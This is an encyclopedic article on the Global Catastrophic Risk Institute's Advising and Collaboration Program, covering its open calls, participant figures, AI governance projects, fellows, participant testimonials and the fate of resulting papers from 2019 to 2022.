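# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's Advising and Collaboration Program

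## What the program is and how it works

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small nonprofit think tank, runs the Advising and Collaboration Program for anyone who wants to work on the largest dangers facing humanity. People send GCRI a short email, and its staff then talk with them about their studies, careers or research. The staff introduce some of them to others in the field and bring some into GCRI's own projects. The program began in 2019 and has run about once a year since, led by GCRI's executive director, Seth Baum. In a 2026 biography, Baum wrote that it had supported over 300 students and professionals in seven years, though taking part can mean as little as one exchange of emails or as much as a jointly written paper.

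Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that severely harms human civilization as a whole, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or a disaster caused by AI. Baum (2015) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, that GCRI concentrates on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm. GCRI's use of the term is therefore close to "existential risk", which many of the forum's readers probably knew better.

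Baum and Tony Barrett founded GCRI in 2011. According to GCRI, their partnership began when they met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main academic and professional society for the study of risk. GCRI has no central office. Its people live in different parts of the world and coordinate by phone and internet, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, its entry in Idealist's directory of nonprofits. The core team was largest in 2021 and 2022, when it had five people, according to GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024). Baum became its only member in late 2024, when Barrett left for a job at the US Department of Homeland Security and stayed on only as a Senior Advisor.

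The research covers many risks, and much of it concerns how they compare or interact. An older GCRI list of topics had seven entries, including nuclear war, AI, nanotechnology and the aftermath of a catastrophe. *Greetings* (Baum 2026), an overview of Baum's work, includes a 2018 model of the probability of nuclear war that covers 14 scenarios and 60 historical incidents. Another study, from 2019, examines whether keeping nuclear explosives ready to deflect asteroids would lower the risk of a collision by more than it raises the risk of war. Baum has written about AI takeover since 2011. He has also worked on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies, institutions and company practices that shape how AI is built and used. A 2021 paper describes how nine types of actors, inside and outside a company, can turn its AI work toward the public interest.

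### From a short email to project work

GCRI opens each round of the program with a public post called the open call. It posted these calls in May 2021, May 2022, August 2023 and September 2024. Replies have no deadline, though GCRI expected to keep the 2022 round open through the summer and the 2023 round open for several months. People who miss a round can still write, and GCRI counts them in the next round.

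The program is open to almost anyone. In 2022, GCRI invited inquiries from people at any career point, including students, with any academic or professional background and from any country. It welcomed both new and existing contacts, and especially encouraged people from underrepresented groups. In its summary of the 2024 round, GCRI described the program as having "practically no barrier to entry" because the only requirement is a short email. In 2022, however, GCRI was most interested in people whose interests overlapped with its own. Someone working on an unrelated risk could still ask for advice, but presumably had less chance of finding a project to join.

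The email is more like a letter of introduction than an application. GCRI asked people who answered a call for a brief account of their background and interests, a CV or a link to a professional website, where they lived, and how they heard about the program. It also asked what they hoped to get out of the contact. In a testimonial GCRI collected from the 2021 round, one participant recalled asking for help finding the right career in answer to that question. The 2022 call also suggested that people offer ideas for how they could contribute to GCRI's projects. GCRI's *Open Call for Advisees and Collaborators, August 2023* (2023) dropped that suggestion and instead asked people which of five themes, if any, interested them.

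The person who received these emails changed with the size of the team. For the third round, in 2021, *GCRI Open Call for Advisees and Collaborators* directed people to McKenna Fitzgerald, a colleague of Baum's. Fitzgerald was the contact again in 2022. Since the 2023 call, the emails have gone to Baum, who also takes inquiries between rounds, though GCRI warns that it may have limited capacity for those.

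For many people, the next step is an advising call, a one-on-one conversation by video or phone. GCRI says participants need not commit much time, and a person can take part through a single call alone. In 2023 GCRI planned to emphasize group conversations more, so that people with related backgrounds could meet one another as well as the staff.

Based on the calls, GCRI introduces participants to each other or to people in its wider professional network. In *AMA Seth Baum Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Baum explained that networking is often the limiting factor for people new to the field, and that the program exists largely to give them an entry point. Introductions are easy to count, but their value is hard to evaluate because one might lead to a job or only to a single email.

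Some participants go on to work on GCRI projects as collaborators. In its 2022 call, GCRI listed research, outreach, co-authored publications and contributions to its "ongoing dialog" among the possibilities. Some of this work is paid. GCRI had money for collaborators in 2021 and 2022, and in 2021 it expected to spend it mainly on projects named in that year's call, though it did not rule out others.

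Co-authorship is a normal part of GCRI's publishing, including outside the program. *Collaborative Publishing with GCRI* explains that global catastrophic risk is complex and crosses many disciplines, so research on it benefits from contributors with different backgrounds. GCRI publishes with early-career scholars who are fairly new to the field, and with mid-career and senior scholars elsewhere whose expertise complements its own. The 2022 call offered program participants co-authorship only "in some cases" and did not specify how much work would earn it, so a participant could collaborate seriously without being named on a paper.

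### A fellowship without applications

GCRI also has a Fellowship Program, which gives the title of GCRI Fellow to people who made exceptional contributions in collaboration with GCRI during a calendar year. GCRI takes no applications and invites people who have already worked with it, unlike most fellowships, which select applicants and then support or train them for a set period. It named its first Fellows in 2021.

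Baum drew the contrast that year in an advice post that included a list of outside fellowships. The Stanford, Cambridge and Swiss Existential Risk Initiatives and the Legal Priorities Project then supported early-career researchers on supervised research projects. Two other programs brought people from relevant fields together in cohorts: the Project on Nuclear Issues, at a large Washington think tank, and an emerging leaders program in biosecurity at Johns Hopkins University. Barrett had taken part in the first and Baum in the second. The US National Academies introduced scientists and engineers to policy work. The list shows what was open to newcomers in 2021 and is now out of date as a guide to where to apply.

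GCRI names people as Fellows because it valued their work, rather than selecting them first and then training them. This order matters when judging the Advising and Collaboration Program, as does the fact that not every Fellow came through it. The title does not require a finished publication. When GCRI announced its three Fellows for 2024, it described their collaborations as ongoing.

### The advice Baum found himself repeating

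Baum noticed that he kept giving people the same advice in private advising calls, and in 2021 GCRI published it as *Common Points of Advice*, a post for students and people early in their careers. The post is the fullest public account of what a participant was likely to hear. GCRI later asked new participants to read it before getting in touch.

Baum first recommends seeking advice from several people. He was drawing on his own experience, and he knew that others might reasonably disagree or know of options he did not. He wrote that his advice was "probably worth something" but cautioned readers against treating it as definitive, and said he might tell a particular person something different in a one-on-one conversation. The warning is warranted because Baum supports his points with stories from his career and the careers of people he has met, and offers no data on how those he advised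 fared afterward.

People most often asked Baum how to prepare, including what to study, which internships to seek, and where to live. Often they worried that they had already taken a wrong turn. Baum answers that there is no single path. Universities have pre-law and pre-med tracks but nothing equivalent for global catastrophic risk, and the subject has so many sides that people can enter it from almost any background. He would rather help people build on their existing interests and abilities than recommend a standard course of study. Baum trained in engineering, took a doctorate in geography with a dissertation on climate change policy, and then held a post-doctoral fellowship in environmental psychology. None of these became the main focus of his work at GCRI. He does not recommend this route to everyone, and thinks he could have done as well with another.

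Baum argues for a balance between specializing and generalizing, but he spends more effort defending generalists. A large field can divide its work among narrow experts, but in his view global catastrophic risk has too many facets for the number of people working on it. Narrow experts also find it harder to work on the overlap between two risks or to apply lessons from one to the other. Some of the people he advised feared that broad skills would leave them unable to compete for jobs. Baum concedes that this can happen, but thinks it often does not, because employers who need an unusual mix of skills struggle to find anyone who has it. Generalists also make better candidates for leadership, since the leader of a mixed team has to be able to talk to everyone on it. Still, any given piece of work needs a focus, and doing it well takes some depth. He therefore suggests that newcomers begin with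 one or a few strong specialties, learn to understand people in other areas, and add further specialties over time.

In GCRI's 2024 annual report, Baum wrote that the institute had faced a "siloed environment", with more interest in targeted work on specific risks than in an agenda that cuts across them. He also took full responsibility for the team's small size and thought GCRI could have done much differently, so the silos are only part of his explanation. An institute looking for support is in a different position from a graduate looking for a job, but if the field favors work on single risks, a young generalist might also be at a disadvantage.

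Baum most wants people to cross the divide between the humanities, social sciences and policy on one side and engineering and the natural sciences on the other. He considers the differences within each side, such as those between philosophy and sociology or between chemistry and computer science, small by comparison. He gives the example of John Kelmelis, a geographer who taught him in graduate school. Kelmelis specialized in remote sensing (the study of the Earth from aircraft and satellites) and spent many years at the US Geological Survey before moving to the State Department. Colleagues there kept asking him questions about every branch of science and technology. When he protested that he lacked the expertise, they told him, in effect, that he was a scientist and should figure it out. Baum has had a similar experience, often serving as the "token social scientist" on projects with engineers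 despite holding a master's degree in engineering. He allows for exceptions, such as analyzing astronomical data on asteroids or writing code for safe AI systems, but thinks even those jobs commonly benefit from some ability to work across the divide.

This preference shapes his suggestions for graduate school. For people with technical backgrounds, he favors science and technology policy programs, such as Carnegie Mellon University's Department of Engineering and Public Policy, where Barrett earned his doctorate. He might suggest certain public policy schools to social scientists, and he mentions public health for people interested in pandemics, though he admits he knows that area less well. He also encourages people to get to know allies outside the field. Risk analysts, science policy researchers and catastrophe insurers rarely describe their work as global catastrophic risk, but they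 deal with similar problems and can offer training or jobs.

Baum's main advice to students already in a graduate program is to finish their degree. Students whose degree is about something else may be tempted by side projects on global catastrophic risk, which can feel like a moral duty. Baum asks them to consider their whole career, because a degree delays some contributions but puts them in a position to make more and better ones later. He applies this advice to his own projects, telling students to put their degree ahead of their work with GCRI whenever the two conflict. An unfinished student project among the program's results may therefore mean only that the student followed his advice.

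For a thesis, Baum recommends choosing a large topic and then a small subtopic within it. Students tend to start with a grand topic and leave their supervisors to narrow it. In Baum's example, a student interested in military AI could study how autonomous underwater drones affect anti-submarine warfare. A student interested in the attention that policymakers give to global catastrophic risk might write the history of US legislation on asteroids and comets. The narrow question is easier to complete and still contributes to the broad one, which the student is well placed to keep studying after graduation.

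Baum also urges students to be practical. Global catastrophic risk is rich in theory, but theory does not directly reduce the risk, so he advises researchers to learn from the practitioners who deal with the risks and to account for their needs in the research. His own idea of practical work has since changed. In July 2026 he wrote that experts like himself had mostly given politically neutral advice directly to government officials, that this excluded ordinary citizens from the process, and that the remedy was to help organize citizens to fight for better policy.

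## The 2019 and 2020 rounds and the AI projects

GCRI began the program in May 2019. It later called the first round "a bit of an experiment" because the staff could not predict how many people would write or whether the conversations would help either side. Robert de Neufville, then GCRI's director of communications, posted the call on the Effective Altruism Forum, described it as "preliminary" and "informal", and received the emails himself.

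De Neufville was looking for experienced scholars and professionals whose work overlapped with GCRI's research on the social and policy side of AI, or with its comparisons between different risks. He also wanted to hear from people in policy, social science or risk analysis who wondered how their expertise might apply. Students and junior professionals could offer to help with GCRI's work or ask for advice about their studies and careers. De Neufville invited other organizations that were hiring to ask whether anyone in GCRI's network would suit them.

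People could write from anywhere, but for logistical reasons GCRI somewhat preferred those in the United States or elsewhere in the Americas. It had no money for collaborators at that point, though it was trying to raise some.

When a forum reader asked what GCRI hoped to get out of the call, de Neufville said it wanted to encourage talented people to pursue careers in the field and to help build a community around it. The call was also a way for GCRI to get to know people. He did not mention GCRI's own research in that answer, although the call had invited people to contribute to it. A year later, GCRI based the whole round on its research projects.

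### Counting the first round

According to GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019), staff interacted with more than 50 people, from undergraduates to senior scholars. They held 40 one-on-one advising sessions, three group advising sessions, five group calls on particular themes, and one in-person meeting. They also made 27 introductions.

The number of people who wrote in during 2019 has to be inferred from later figures. In GCRI's *Summary of the 2021 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2021), Baum reported 96 respondents, 25% more than in any previous year, so the busiest earlier year had about 77 (96 divided by 1.25). That year was most likely 2019, since only 60 people answered the 2020 call. The same method can be checked against introductions. GCRI made 44 in 2021, which it described as 60% more than in any previous year. This implies an earlier high of about 27.5, close to the 27 it had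 reported for 2019.

The same summary seems to conflict with the figure of "more than 50" for 2019. GCRI spoke to 81 respondents in 2021, which Baum described as more than twice as many people as in any earlier year, so it would have spoken to 40 or fewer in 2019. The figure of "more than 50" presumably includes people who only joined a group session or exchanged emails.

GCRI reported that its main expense for the round was a $150 subscription to an internet phone service. This leaves out staff time, which was surely the larger cost. Gordon Irlam, a donor, had given GCRI $250,000 for work on AI, mainly to fund de Neufville and Baum during 2019. Another organization could run a similar program for $150 only if its staff's salaries were already funded.

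GCRI concluded from the round that there was a large unmet demand for career support, especially in places without much of a global catastrophic risk community. The response makes that plausible. GCRI also thought the round had demonstrated the value of its expertise. The figures support this less well, because a count of advising sessions does not measure the quality of the advice.

GCRI published one participant's account of the round, by Jia Yuan Loke, a recent graduate working on AI policy. In April 2019 Loke had moved home to Singapore to become a research associate at the Centre for AI and Data Governance, a fairly new group at Singapore Management University. He had first contacted GCRI while at university and got back in touch that summer through the program. He fits GCRI's picture of someone far from the field's main centers, but he already had the job and knew GCRI before the round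 began, so the program was not what started him in AI policy.

### Nine AI projects

Irlam gave GCRI another $250,000 for AI work in 2020. For the second round, in January, GCRI invited people to ask for advice or collaborate on nine AI projects, all funded by that donation. Several of the projects concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think across many subjects rather than perform one narrow task. GCRI asked people with other interests to wait for a broader call later in the year.

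| Project | What GCRI planned | Respondents interested |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate governance | Improve ethics and safety practices at companies that develop AI for profit | 19 |
| AGI survey | Update a 2017 survey of AGI projects and interview people working on them | 14 |
| International institutions | Evaluate and promote international bodies to govern AI | 14 |
| National security | Study how military AI could affect catastrophic risk, including nuclear war | 10 |
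| Transfer of safety techniques | Get technical safety solutions into the projects that build AI | 8 |
| Collective action | Encourage AI developers to cooperate and avoid dangerous competition | 5 |
| Ethics | Assess the bias toward humans in AI ethics | 5 |
| Expert judgment | Find the best ways to use experts' opinions about long-term AI | 5 |
| Global strategy for AGI | Develop ways to keep the world secure as countries or companies compete over AGI | Not reported |

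The figures come from the summary that GCRI (2020) published after the round. They total 80 expressions of interest from 60 respondents, so some must have named more than one project.

GCRI had especially wanted people with expertise in corporate governance and in the transfer of safety techniques. It did well at finding people for the first and less well for the second, which is a more obscure subject. Researchers often develop safety techniques outside the groups that build AI, and someone then has to persuade those groups to use the techniques. Irlam donated for a similar reason. In a statement that GCRI published, Irlam argued that it matters enormously whether developers heed the recommendations of technical safety researchers.

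GCRI spoke to 36 of the 60 respondents and to another nine people through an online effective altruism conference. It did not explain why it didn't speak to the other 24 respondents. The staff held 41 one-on-one advising calls, so most participants probably had only one. They made 13 introductions, about half as many as in 2019. The respondents lived in more than 17 countries, mostly in North America and Europe, with some in Singapore, Australia, Israel and Colombia. Many wanted to know how to get into the field, particularly its work on AI and policy.

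In its annual report, GCRI said it spoke to 50 people in 2020, five more than in its earlier summary. That summary covered only January to July, so the extra five may be people it spoke to later in the year.

### The pandemic, the money and the missing second round

The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the round at first, but GCRI ran it more or less as planned. Its staff already worked remotely, so they could keep talking to people by phone and video even as conference organizers had to cancel or postpone their events. GCRI stopped taking new participants on June 9.

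The larger change from 2019 was that GCRI could now pay some collaborators. It offered small sums to selected participants who had made substantial contributions to the AI projects, while others volunteered. GCRI regretted having so little to offer. It did not publish the amounts or the number of people it paid. At the end of the year, GCRI judged that funding collaborators part-time and temporarily had been a great success, partly because it could work with talented people who were not available full-time. It planned to do more of this in 2021.

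GCRI apparently never held the broader second round. In its summary, GCRI still expected to hold one later in 2020, but its annual report describes a single round, and in 2022 it called that year's program its "fourth annual" one, which implies there was only one in 2020. The next open call came in May 2021, so anyone interested in asteroids or nuclear war who followed the January 2020 instructions literally would have waited 16 months.

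### The papers

The first major publication from the nine projects was the new AGI survey, by McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum. GCRI had described the work as especially suitable for students and people early in their careers, since it involved searching for AGI projects missing from the 2017 survey and updating the older descriptions. According to *Publications*, Baum's annotated list of his work, they found 72 projects in 37 countries on six continents. They classified each project by factors relevant to risk, ethics and policy. Baum had found 45 projects in 30 countries in the 2017 survey, which he wrote alone.

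The increase from 45 to 72 may overstate growth because the two numbers are not directly comparable. According to GCRI's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, a post introducing the paper, better methods made it possible to find more projects than before. Some of the 27 additional projects could therefore have existed in 2017 without Baum finding them.

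In GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021), Baum wrote that the survey also showed the projects had become smaller and more geographically diverse, and that fewer shared their code openly. More of them had humanitarian goals and fewer had purely intellectual ones. The change of method could explain part of this too, since a more thorough search is likely to find small projects in unexpected places. Baum also reported that the projects had become more concentrated in private corporations, which made GCRI's corporate governance work look better timed.

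That work produced the 2021 paper on nine types of actors, which Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Baum published in the journal *Information*. A company may profit from developing AI in ways that harm the public. The actors who could push it the other way are managers, workers, investors, corporate partners, industry consortia, nonprofit organizations, the public, the media and governments. The three found that in many cases the best results come when several of these work together. For anyone planning a campaign or a regulation, this suggests looking for allies inside the company as well as applying pressure from outside. GCRI called the paper a "blueprint", which is a stronger claim than Baum's own description of it as a survey.

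Cihon, Schuett and Baum then wrote about AI certification with Moritz Kleinaltenkamp. Certification was not one of the nine projects, but it addresses a problem in corporate governance. A company usually knows far more about its AI than its customers or the government do, and outsiders may be unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one. A certificate can help by showing that an AI system, the group that develops it or an individual who works on it has met a particular standard.

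GCRI described this as the first research study of certification for AI governance. The authors found only seven certification programs, some already running and others proposed. Because there was so little experience with certification in AI, they used research from other fields to work out how it could succeed. They also discussed certification for future systems as capable as humans.

Two more of the projects led to papers in 2021. De Neufville and Baum wrote an introduction to collective action on AI because they thought earlier work had neglected the wider social science literature. They focused especially on dangerous races between developers. Andrea Owe and Baum examined the place of nonhumans in AI ethics. They found that the field centered heavily on humans, even in slogans such as "AI for people", and argued that neglecting nonhumans could have catastrophic consequences if it influenced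 the design of advanced AI.

### Whether advising helped the research

GCRI's staff had limited time, and advising strangers left them less of it for research. After the 2020 round, GCRI acknowledged that advising and research might seem to be at odds, but said its experience showed that "there can be a synergy" between them. Some evidence supports this modest claim. Several of the people GCRI spoke to that year went on to contribute to its projects, and two of the twelve GCRI Fellows named in 2021 had taken part in the program only in earlier years.

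The papers provide weaker support, because the authors whose backgrounds GCRI has described came to the institute by other routes. GCRI hired Fitzgerald, who led the AGI survey, through a competitive search. De Neufville had been involved with GCRI since 2013. Owe first worked with it in 2018 as an intern during her master's degree and returned on contract in 2020.

Any of the remaining four, Boddy, Cihon, Schuett and Kleinaltenkamp, could have come through the program, but GCRI named none of the contributing participants in its summary of the round or its 2020 annual report. GCRI wrote in the annual report that it had both recruited people from the program and started projects with others from its networks, so a co-author from outside GCRI could belong to either group.

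The timing of the publications fits GCRI's claim somewhat better. All five academic papers it reported for 2020 were by Baum alone, judging by Baum's own list, whereas all nine of its publications for 2021 had more than one author. Work from collaborations begun in 2020 would have been published at about that time. But GCRI also hired Fitzgerald and Owe in this period and had more money to pay outside contributors, so it might have published more joint work even without the program.

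Any harm to the research is just as hard to measure. GCRI reported five publications for 2019, fewer than in earlier years. It attributed the drop to the timing of peer review, its own excessive caution and the time de Neufville needed to settle into his first full-time year. De Neufville also handled the new program's correspondence that year, but GCRI did not mention this as a possible reason.

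If the 2020 round helped the research, its narrow scope was probably a large part of the reason. GCRI had invited people to discuss projects it was already funded to carry out, so it could also find useful collaborators while giving career advice. Advising a student about pandemics or asteroids would have done much less for those AI projects.

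## The 2021 round and its collaborators

GCRI opened its third round on May 12, 2021. Unlike the 2020 round, it was open to people interested in any global catastrophic risk, although the staff were most interested in responses about nine of their own projects. By October 31, GCRI had heard from 96 people and spoken to 81 of them. It counted 99 one-on-one advising calls and 44 introductions, and described the round as its most successful yet "in terms of both quantity and quality".

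GCRI averaged little more than one call per person. If everyone it spoke to had at least one call, at most 18 people had a second. Participants who joined projects talked with the staff much more often, so either they accounted for most of the repeat calls or GCRI didn't count project meetings as advising.

GCRI spoke to a larger share of respondents than in 2020, when it spoke to 36 of 60, and it had more people to speak with them. Fitzgerald helped manage the round, and Owe, by then full-time, also advised participants. Three other organizations helped spread the call: 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice; Women and Non-Binary Altruism Mentorship (WANBAM), where Fitzgerald was a mentor; and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies.

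Irlam and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which channels grants from a few large donors, supported the round. Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists two grants for 2021: $200,000 from Irlam's foundation for AI projects, and $257,000 given through the fund by Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. Together they exceeded GCRI's annual budget of about $400,000, so they evidently paid for much more than the program. GCRI did not give a separate cost for the round.

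The respondents lived in more than 24 countries. Most were in the United States or the United Kingdom, but some were in India, China, Argentina, Jordan and Tahiti. They ranged from undergraduates to senior professionals and, as in 2020, many hoped to work on AI and policy.

### Interest in the nine projects

Four of the nine projects continued subjects from the 2020 list: national security, the ethics of nonhumans, expert judgment and the transfer of safety techniques. The other five covered subjects new to the program.

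| Project | What GCRI was working on | Respondents interested |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | Which policies affect catastrophic risk, and outreach to policymakers in the US and abroad | 39 |
| China-West relations | Whether better relations could reduce the risk, especially from competition to build advanced AI | 21 |
| National security | AI and nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI | 16 |
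| Nonhumans in AI ethics | How the design and use of AI should reflect concern for animals, ecosystems and AI systems themselves | 15 |
| Forecasting | How to forecast rare and unprecedented events | 13 |
| Transfer of safety techniques | How to get outside groups' safety techniques into AI projects | 4 |
| Nonhumans in global catastrophic risk | Definitions of catastrophe that include harm to nonhumans | 3 |
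| Expert judgment | Better ways to gather experts' views on long-term AI | 2 |
| Near-Earth objects | Whether someone could mistake an asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack and start a war | 2 |

These add up to 115 expressions of interest. Some people wrote about subjects outside the list, including biosecurity, climate change, psychology and theology.

For its AI policy project, GCRI especially wanted people who were not already coordinating with others in the field. For relations with China, it hoped to hear from specialists and from people from China. The near-Earth object project needed a student or early-career researcher to help refine an existing risk model. On the transfer of safety techniques, the staff had found very little relevant research and welcomed any suggestions. They received four inquiries on that topic, half as many as in 2020, although more people responded overall.

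The number of people interested in a project was a poor predictor of the collaborations that followed. AI policy was by far the most popular subject, but none of the three presentations from the round was about it. One was about near-Earth objects, which had attracted two people, and it addressed a different question from the one in the call. Another was on a subject that GCRI had not listed. Some help with AI policy may not have produced academic work, since much of that project was outreach.

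### The first Fellows and a conference

GCRI named its first 12 Fellows that year. Eight had taken part in the 2021 round, two had taken part only in earlier rounds, and two had come to GCRI some other way. GCRI said the Fellows came from seven countries, ranged from undergraduates to senior professionals, and had contributed research, policy outreach and program development.

GCRI created the fellowship, a late addition to the year's plans, because it had so many excellent collaborators. People who wrote in that May therefore could not have been working toward the title. Those eight Fellows were about one in ten of the people GCRI spoke to. GCRI saw the number as a testament to the program's value for collaborative work. The number is good evidence that the program had become a main source of the collaborators GCRI valued most, but weaker evidence about the work, because GCRI ran the program,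 supervised much of the work and chose the Fellows.

Four participants, none of whom had attended before, were due to present research at the annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, held online from December 5 to 9. GCRI's *Society for Risk Analysis Meetings* lists sessions on global catastrophic risk for most years back to 2010, but for 2021 it lists posters instead. Posters often present work still in progress and are usually easier to get accepted than journal articles. Early-career researchers led all three posters, and Baum was the last-named author on each.

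### How Dakota Norris moved from advice to a project

GCRI also published testimonials from six participants it chose. They were hardly typical, since four were the conference presenters and at least three were Fellows. Five were still working with GCRI when they wrote, which is a good reason to discount their praise. The testimonials are more useful for their descriptions of what the staff did. Baum's own list of presentations confirms that the posters were presented.

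Dakota Norris's account covers the longest period. Norris, a member of the Gwich'in First Nation in Canada, first took part in 2019, interested in global catastrophic risk "from a business perspective" but with little idea how to combine the two. GCRI introduced Norris to several people in the field, who gave detailed feedback on Norris's ideas. The staff sent long reading lists, suggested projects, and discussed the research ideas Norris proposed, including the difficulties each would face.

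Norris also began to help GCRI in small ways, commenting on an article it was about to submit and spending a few hours formatting another. GCRI invited Norris to discussions on related topics. By then the exchange had gone beyond career advice, but Norris did not yet have a research project with GCRI.

Norris then worked on Indigenous development and climate change. This work shifted Norris's interest to how Indigenous topics relate to global catastrophic risk, and Norris contacted GCRI again to discuss possible projects. By 2021, Norris was a master's student at the University of Saskatchewan, studying energy security in Indigenous communities, and had taken part in all three rounds.

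They settled on a project about moral circle expansion, the widening of the group of beings whose interests people take into account. Someone's moral circle might grow from family and neighbors to include foreigners, animals or future generations. Norris worked with Baum and another participant, Manon Gouiran, on whether such a change could improve the management of global catastrophic risks. The idea is intuitively plausible, since people who care about future generations have more reason to prevent a disaster that would harm them. Norris did not explain how the project related to Indigenous topics.

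Norris found it most helpful that the staff took the time to explain their reasoning at every stage, from defining the project and finding literature to considering the ethical views behind different ideas. The project led to a poster and a 2021 Fellowship, and Norris expected a publication eventually.

The poster came two years after the first email, and the work that changed Norris's interests happened outside GCRI. GCRI gave detailed help early on and offered it again when Norris returned with a different question. Annual figures don't capture this well, because Norris presumably counts as a separate participant in each of the three rounds, and the poster belongs to the last round even though GCRI did much of the advising earlier.

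### The other five accounts

Gouiran was beginning a summer research project with the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative when she answered the call. She wanted a research career but hadn't chosen a topic. Baum discussed with her whether she should do a PhD, and introduced her to other people when he couldn't answer her questions. Working with Norris then helped her refine her plans and gave her practice in interdisciplinary research. The Swiss program was also supporting her at the time, so GCRI was probably not the only influence.

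Aaron Martin, a doctoral student in sociology at Rutgers University, came with a more developed interest. Martin studied how societies use predictive tools to govern risk, and had followed GCRI for a long time. Martin thought too few sociologists work on global catastrophic risk, even though the social and political conditions that produce a risk also affect whether anyone can reduce it. After several conversations, Martin and Baum agreed to study how much attention policymakers give to extreme risks, using three decades of US policy on near-Earth objects. The topic closely resembles the thesis on asteroid legislation that Baum suggested in his advice post that year. Martin acknowledged that GCRI had already come up with many of the paper's main ideas, so Martin was joining a GCRI project more than GCRI was helping with a student's.

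Uliana Certan came to GCRI through a personal introduction. She had studied international relations, politics and economics, and struggled to choose a specialty. She found 80,000 Hours and joined the effective altruism community. WANBAM then accepted her as a mentee, and its Kathryn Mecrow-Flynn introduced her to Fitzgerald, who became her mentor. Baum brought her into several projects on military AI. Certan recalled that whenever she told Baum she had never done something, he responded with enthusiasm. Anyone could email GCRI, but Certan's experience suggests that belonging to an existing network helped.

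Allan Suresh, a final-year undergraduate at the National Institute of Technology in Karnataka, India, wrote to GCRI in August 2021 looking for an internship. GCRI had none to offer, so Suresh joined the program instead and asked to work on the transfer of safety techniques, one of the least popular projects. Suresh commented on the paper, which was already mostly complete. Baum advised Suresh on careers in technical AI safety and said to put college work first. Baum later invited Suresh to join Owe on a new project about ethical frameworks that developers could build into AI systems. Suresh had been unsure about being able to contribute to AI safety, and said the experience had confirmed the decision to try.

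Courtney Tee had finished a graduate degree and become interested in catastrophic risk, but had little idea how to start a career in it. Tee described guidance and introductions from GCRI rather than a research project. A year after the first call, Tee got a job in measurement and strategy at the One Earth Future Foundation, a peacemaking organization, and gave much of the credit to the network GCRI had helped to build.

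Of the six accounts, only Tee's describes advice that had already led to a job. The timing suggests that advice from an earlier year deserves part of the credit. Tee's first call came a year before the new job, and GCRI published the testimonials before the December conference, less than seven months after the 2021 round opened, so the call must have taken place in 2020 or earlier. An introduction can take a long time to lead to anything, so a summary written a few weeks after a round closes will miss most of what follows.

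### What became of the papers

In its 2021 annual report, GCRI expected the year's collaborations to produce "multiple co-authored research papers". It planned to continue the conference research in 2022. Martin hoped to submit the near-Earth object paper shortly after the meeting, and Gouiran wrote that the moral circle paper was in preparation.

As of July 2026, none of the six appeared as a co-author on Baum's list of research publications. Publishing delays don't explain this well, because more than four years had passed and the list includes papers that journals have accepted but not yet assigned to an issue. No published paper has turned up under the title of the near-Earth object poster or the moral circle poster. Either could have been published under a new title, and any of the six could have published related work without Baum, which his list would not show.

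Certan and Baum's poster, on military AI and global catastrophic risk, also has no corresponding paper on the list. Certan had expected a long relationship with GCRI and was the lead author on another group project. She later moved away from military AI but stayed in international security, broadly understood. According to her Atlantic Council staff biography, *Uliana Certan*, she co-wrote work on energy sanctions against Russia at another Washington think tank and then became an assistant director for European engagement at the council's Global Energy Center. Her GCRI work appears there as research on autonomous weapons.

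The paper on transferring safety techniques is the most surprising absence. It was mostly complete when Suresh joined, so it didn't depend on a newcomer finding time to write it, and GCRI had been working on the subject since at least January 2020. Yet Baum's list has no paper devoted to the subject, with or without Suresh as a coauthor. GCRI may have found the subject difficult, having found so little earlier research on it, or may have given priority to other work.

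Those priorities changed in 2022. According to GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022), the institute began the year focused on research projects, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February shifted its attention toward public commentary on nuclear war. Owe, who was leading the ethics project that Suresh had joined, left at the end of the year. GCRI reported nine publications for 2022, and none matches the projects the six had described. GCRI did not say it had dropped those projects because of the war, and ordinary causes, such as students returning to their degrees, could explain some of the missing papers.

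Baum had published with junior colleagues before. In his CV, he marks co-authors who were his advisees, assistants or interns, and four of them appear on five publications from 2013 to 2018. He marks none after that, although the program began in 2019. The marks are an imperfect guide, since he leaves Fitzgerald unmarked on the 2020 AGI survey though she was then a research assistant at GCRI.

The six were also a small part of the round. GCRI spoke to at least 75 other people, some of whom may have contributed to papers without GCRI identifying them as participants. One of the four Fellows GCRI honored for their work the following year had taken part in the 2021 round.

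## The rounds from 2022 onward

The fourth round ran from May 17 to October 15, 2022, and was smaller than the 2021 round in almost every respect. According to GCRI's *Summary of the 2022 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2022), 73 people answered the open call, down from 96. The staff spoke to 48 of them, held 54 one-on-one advising calls and made 22 introductions, half as many as in 2021. In its annual report, GCRI wrote that it had spoken to 54 respondents, but 54 is probably the number of calls.

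The respondents lived in more than 26 countries, including Rwanda, Kenya and Nepal. GCRI counted their interests by subject:

| Subject | Respondents interested |
|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risk in general | 17 |
| AI ethics | 11 |
| AI policy | 10 |
| AI governance | 7 |
| Biosecurity and pandemics | 7 |
| AI scenarios | 5 |
| Nuclear security | 5 |

After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, GCRI described nuclear war as one of the round's main interests. It wrote in its annual report that most participants were interested in AI ethics, AI policy or nuclear war risk. The figures don't support this well. Only five people named nuclear security, and at most 26 of the 73 respondents named any of the three subjects. Some of those who asked about global catastrophic risk in general may have had the war in mind. Still, the invasion seems to have changed GCRI's work more than it changed the subjects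 people wrote in about.

GCRI said it "collaborated with fewer people" than in 2021, though it thought their contributions excellent. It did not say how many there were or why the number fell. A lack of staff time seems a more likely reason than a lack of money. The team had turned to public commentary on the war, while Gordon Irlam supported the round and the open call offered some funding for project work.

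By the end of 2022, GCRI planned to keep helping newcomers but was unsure whether to do so through new rounds of the program or "in some other format". It had enough money to operate until early 2024 on a budget of about $350,000 a year, and it told prospective donors that more funding would let it continue working with outside collaborators.

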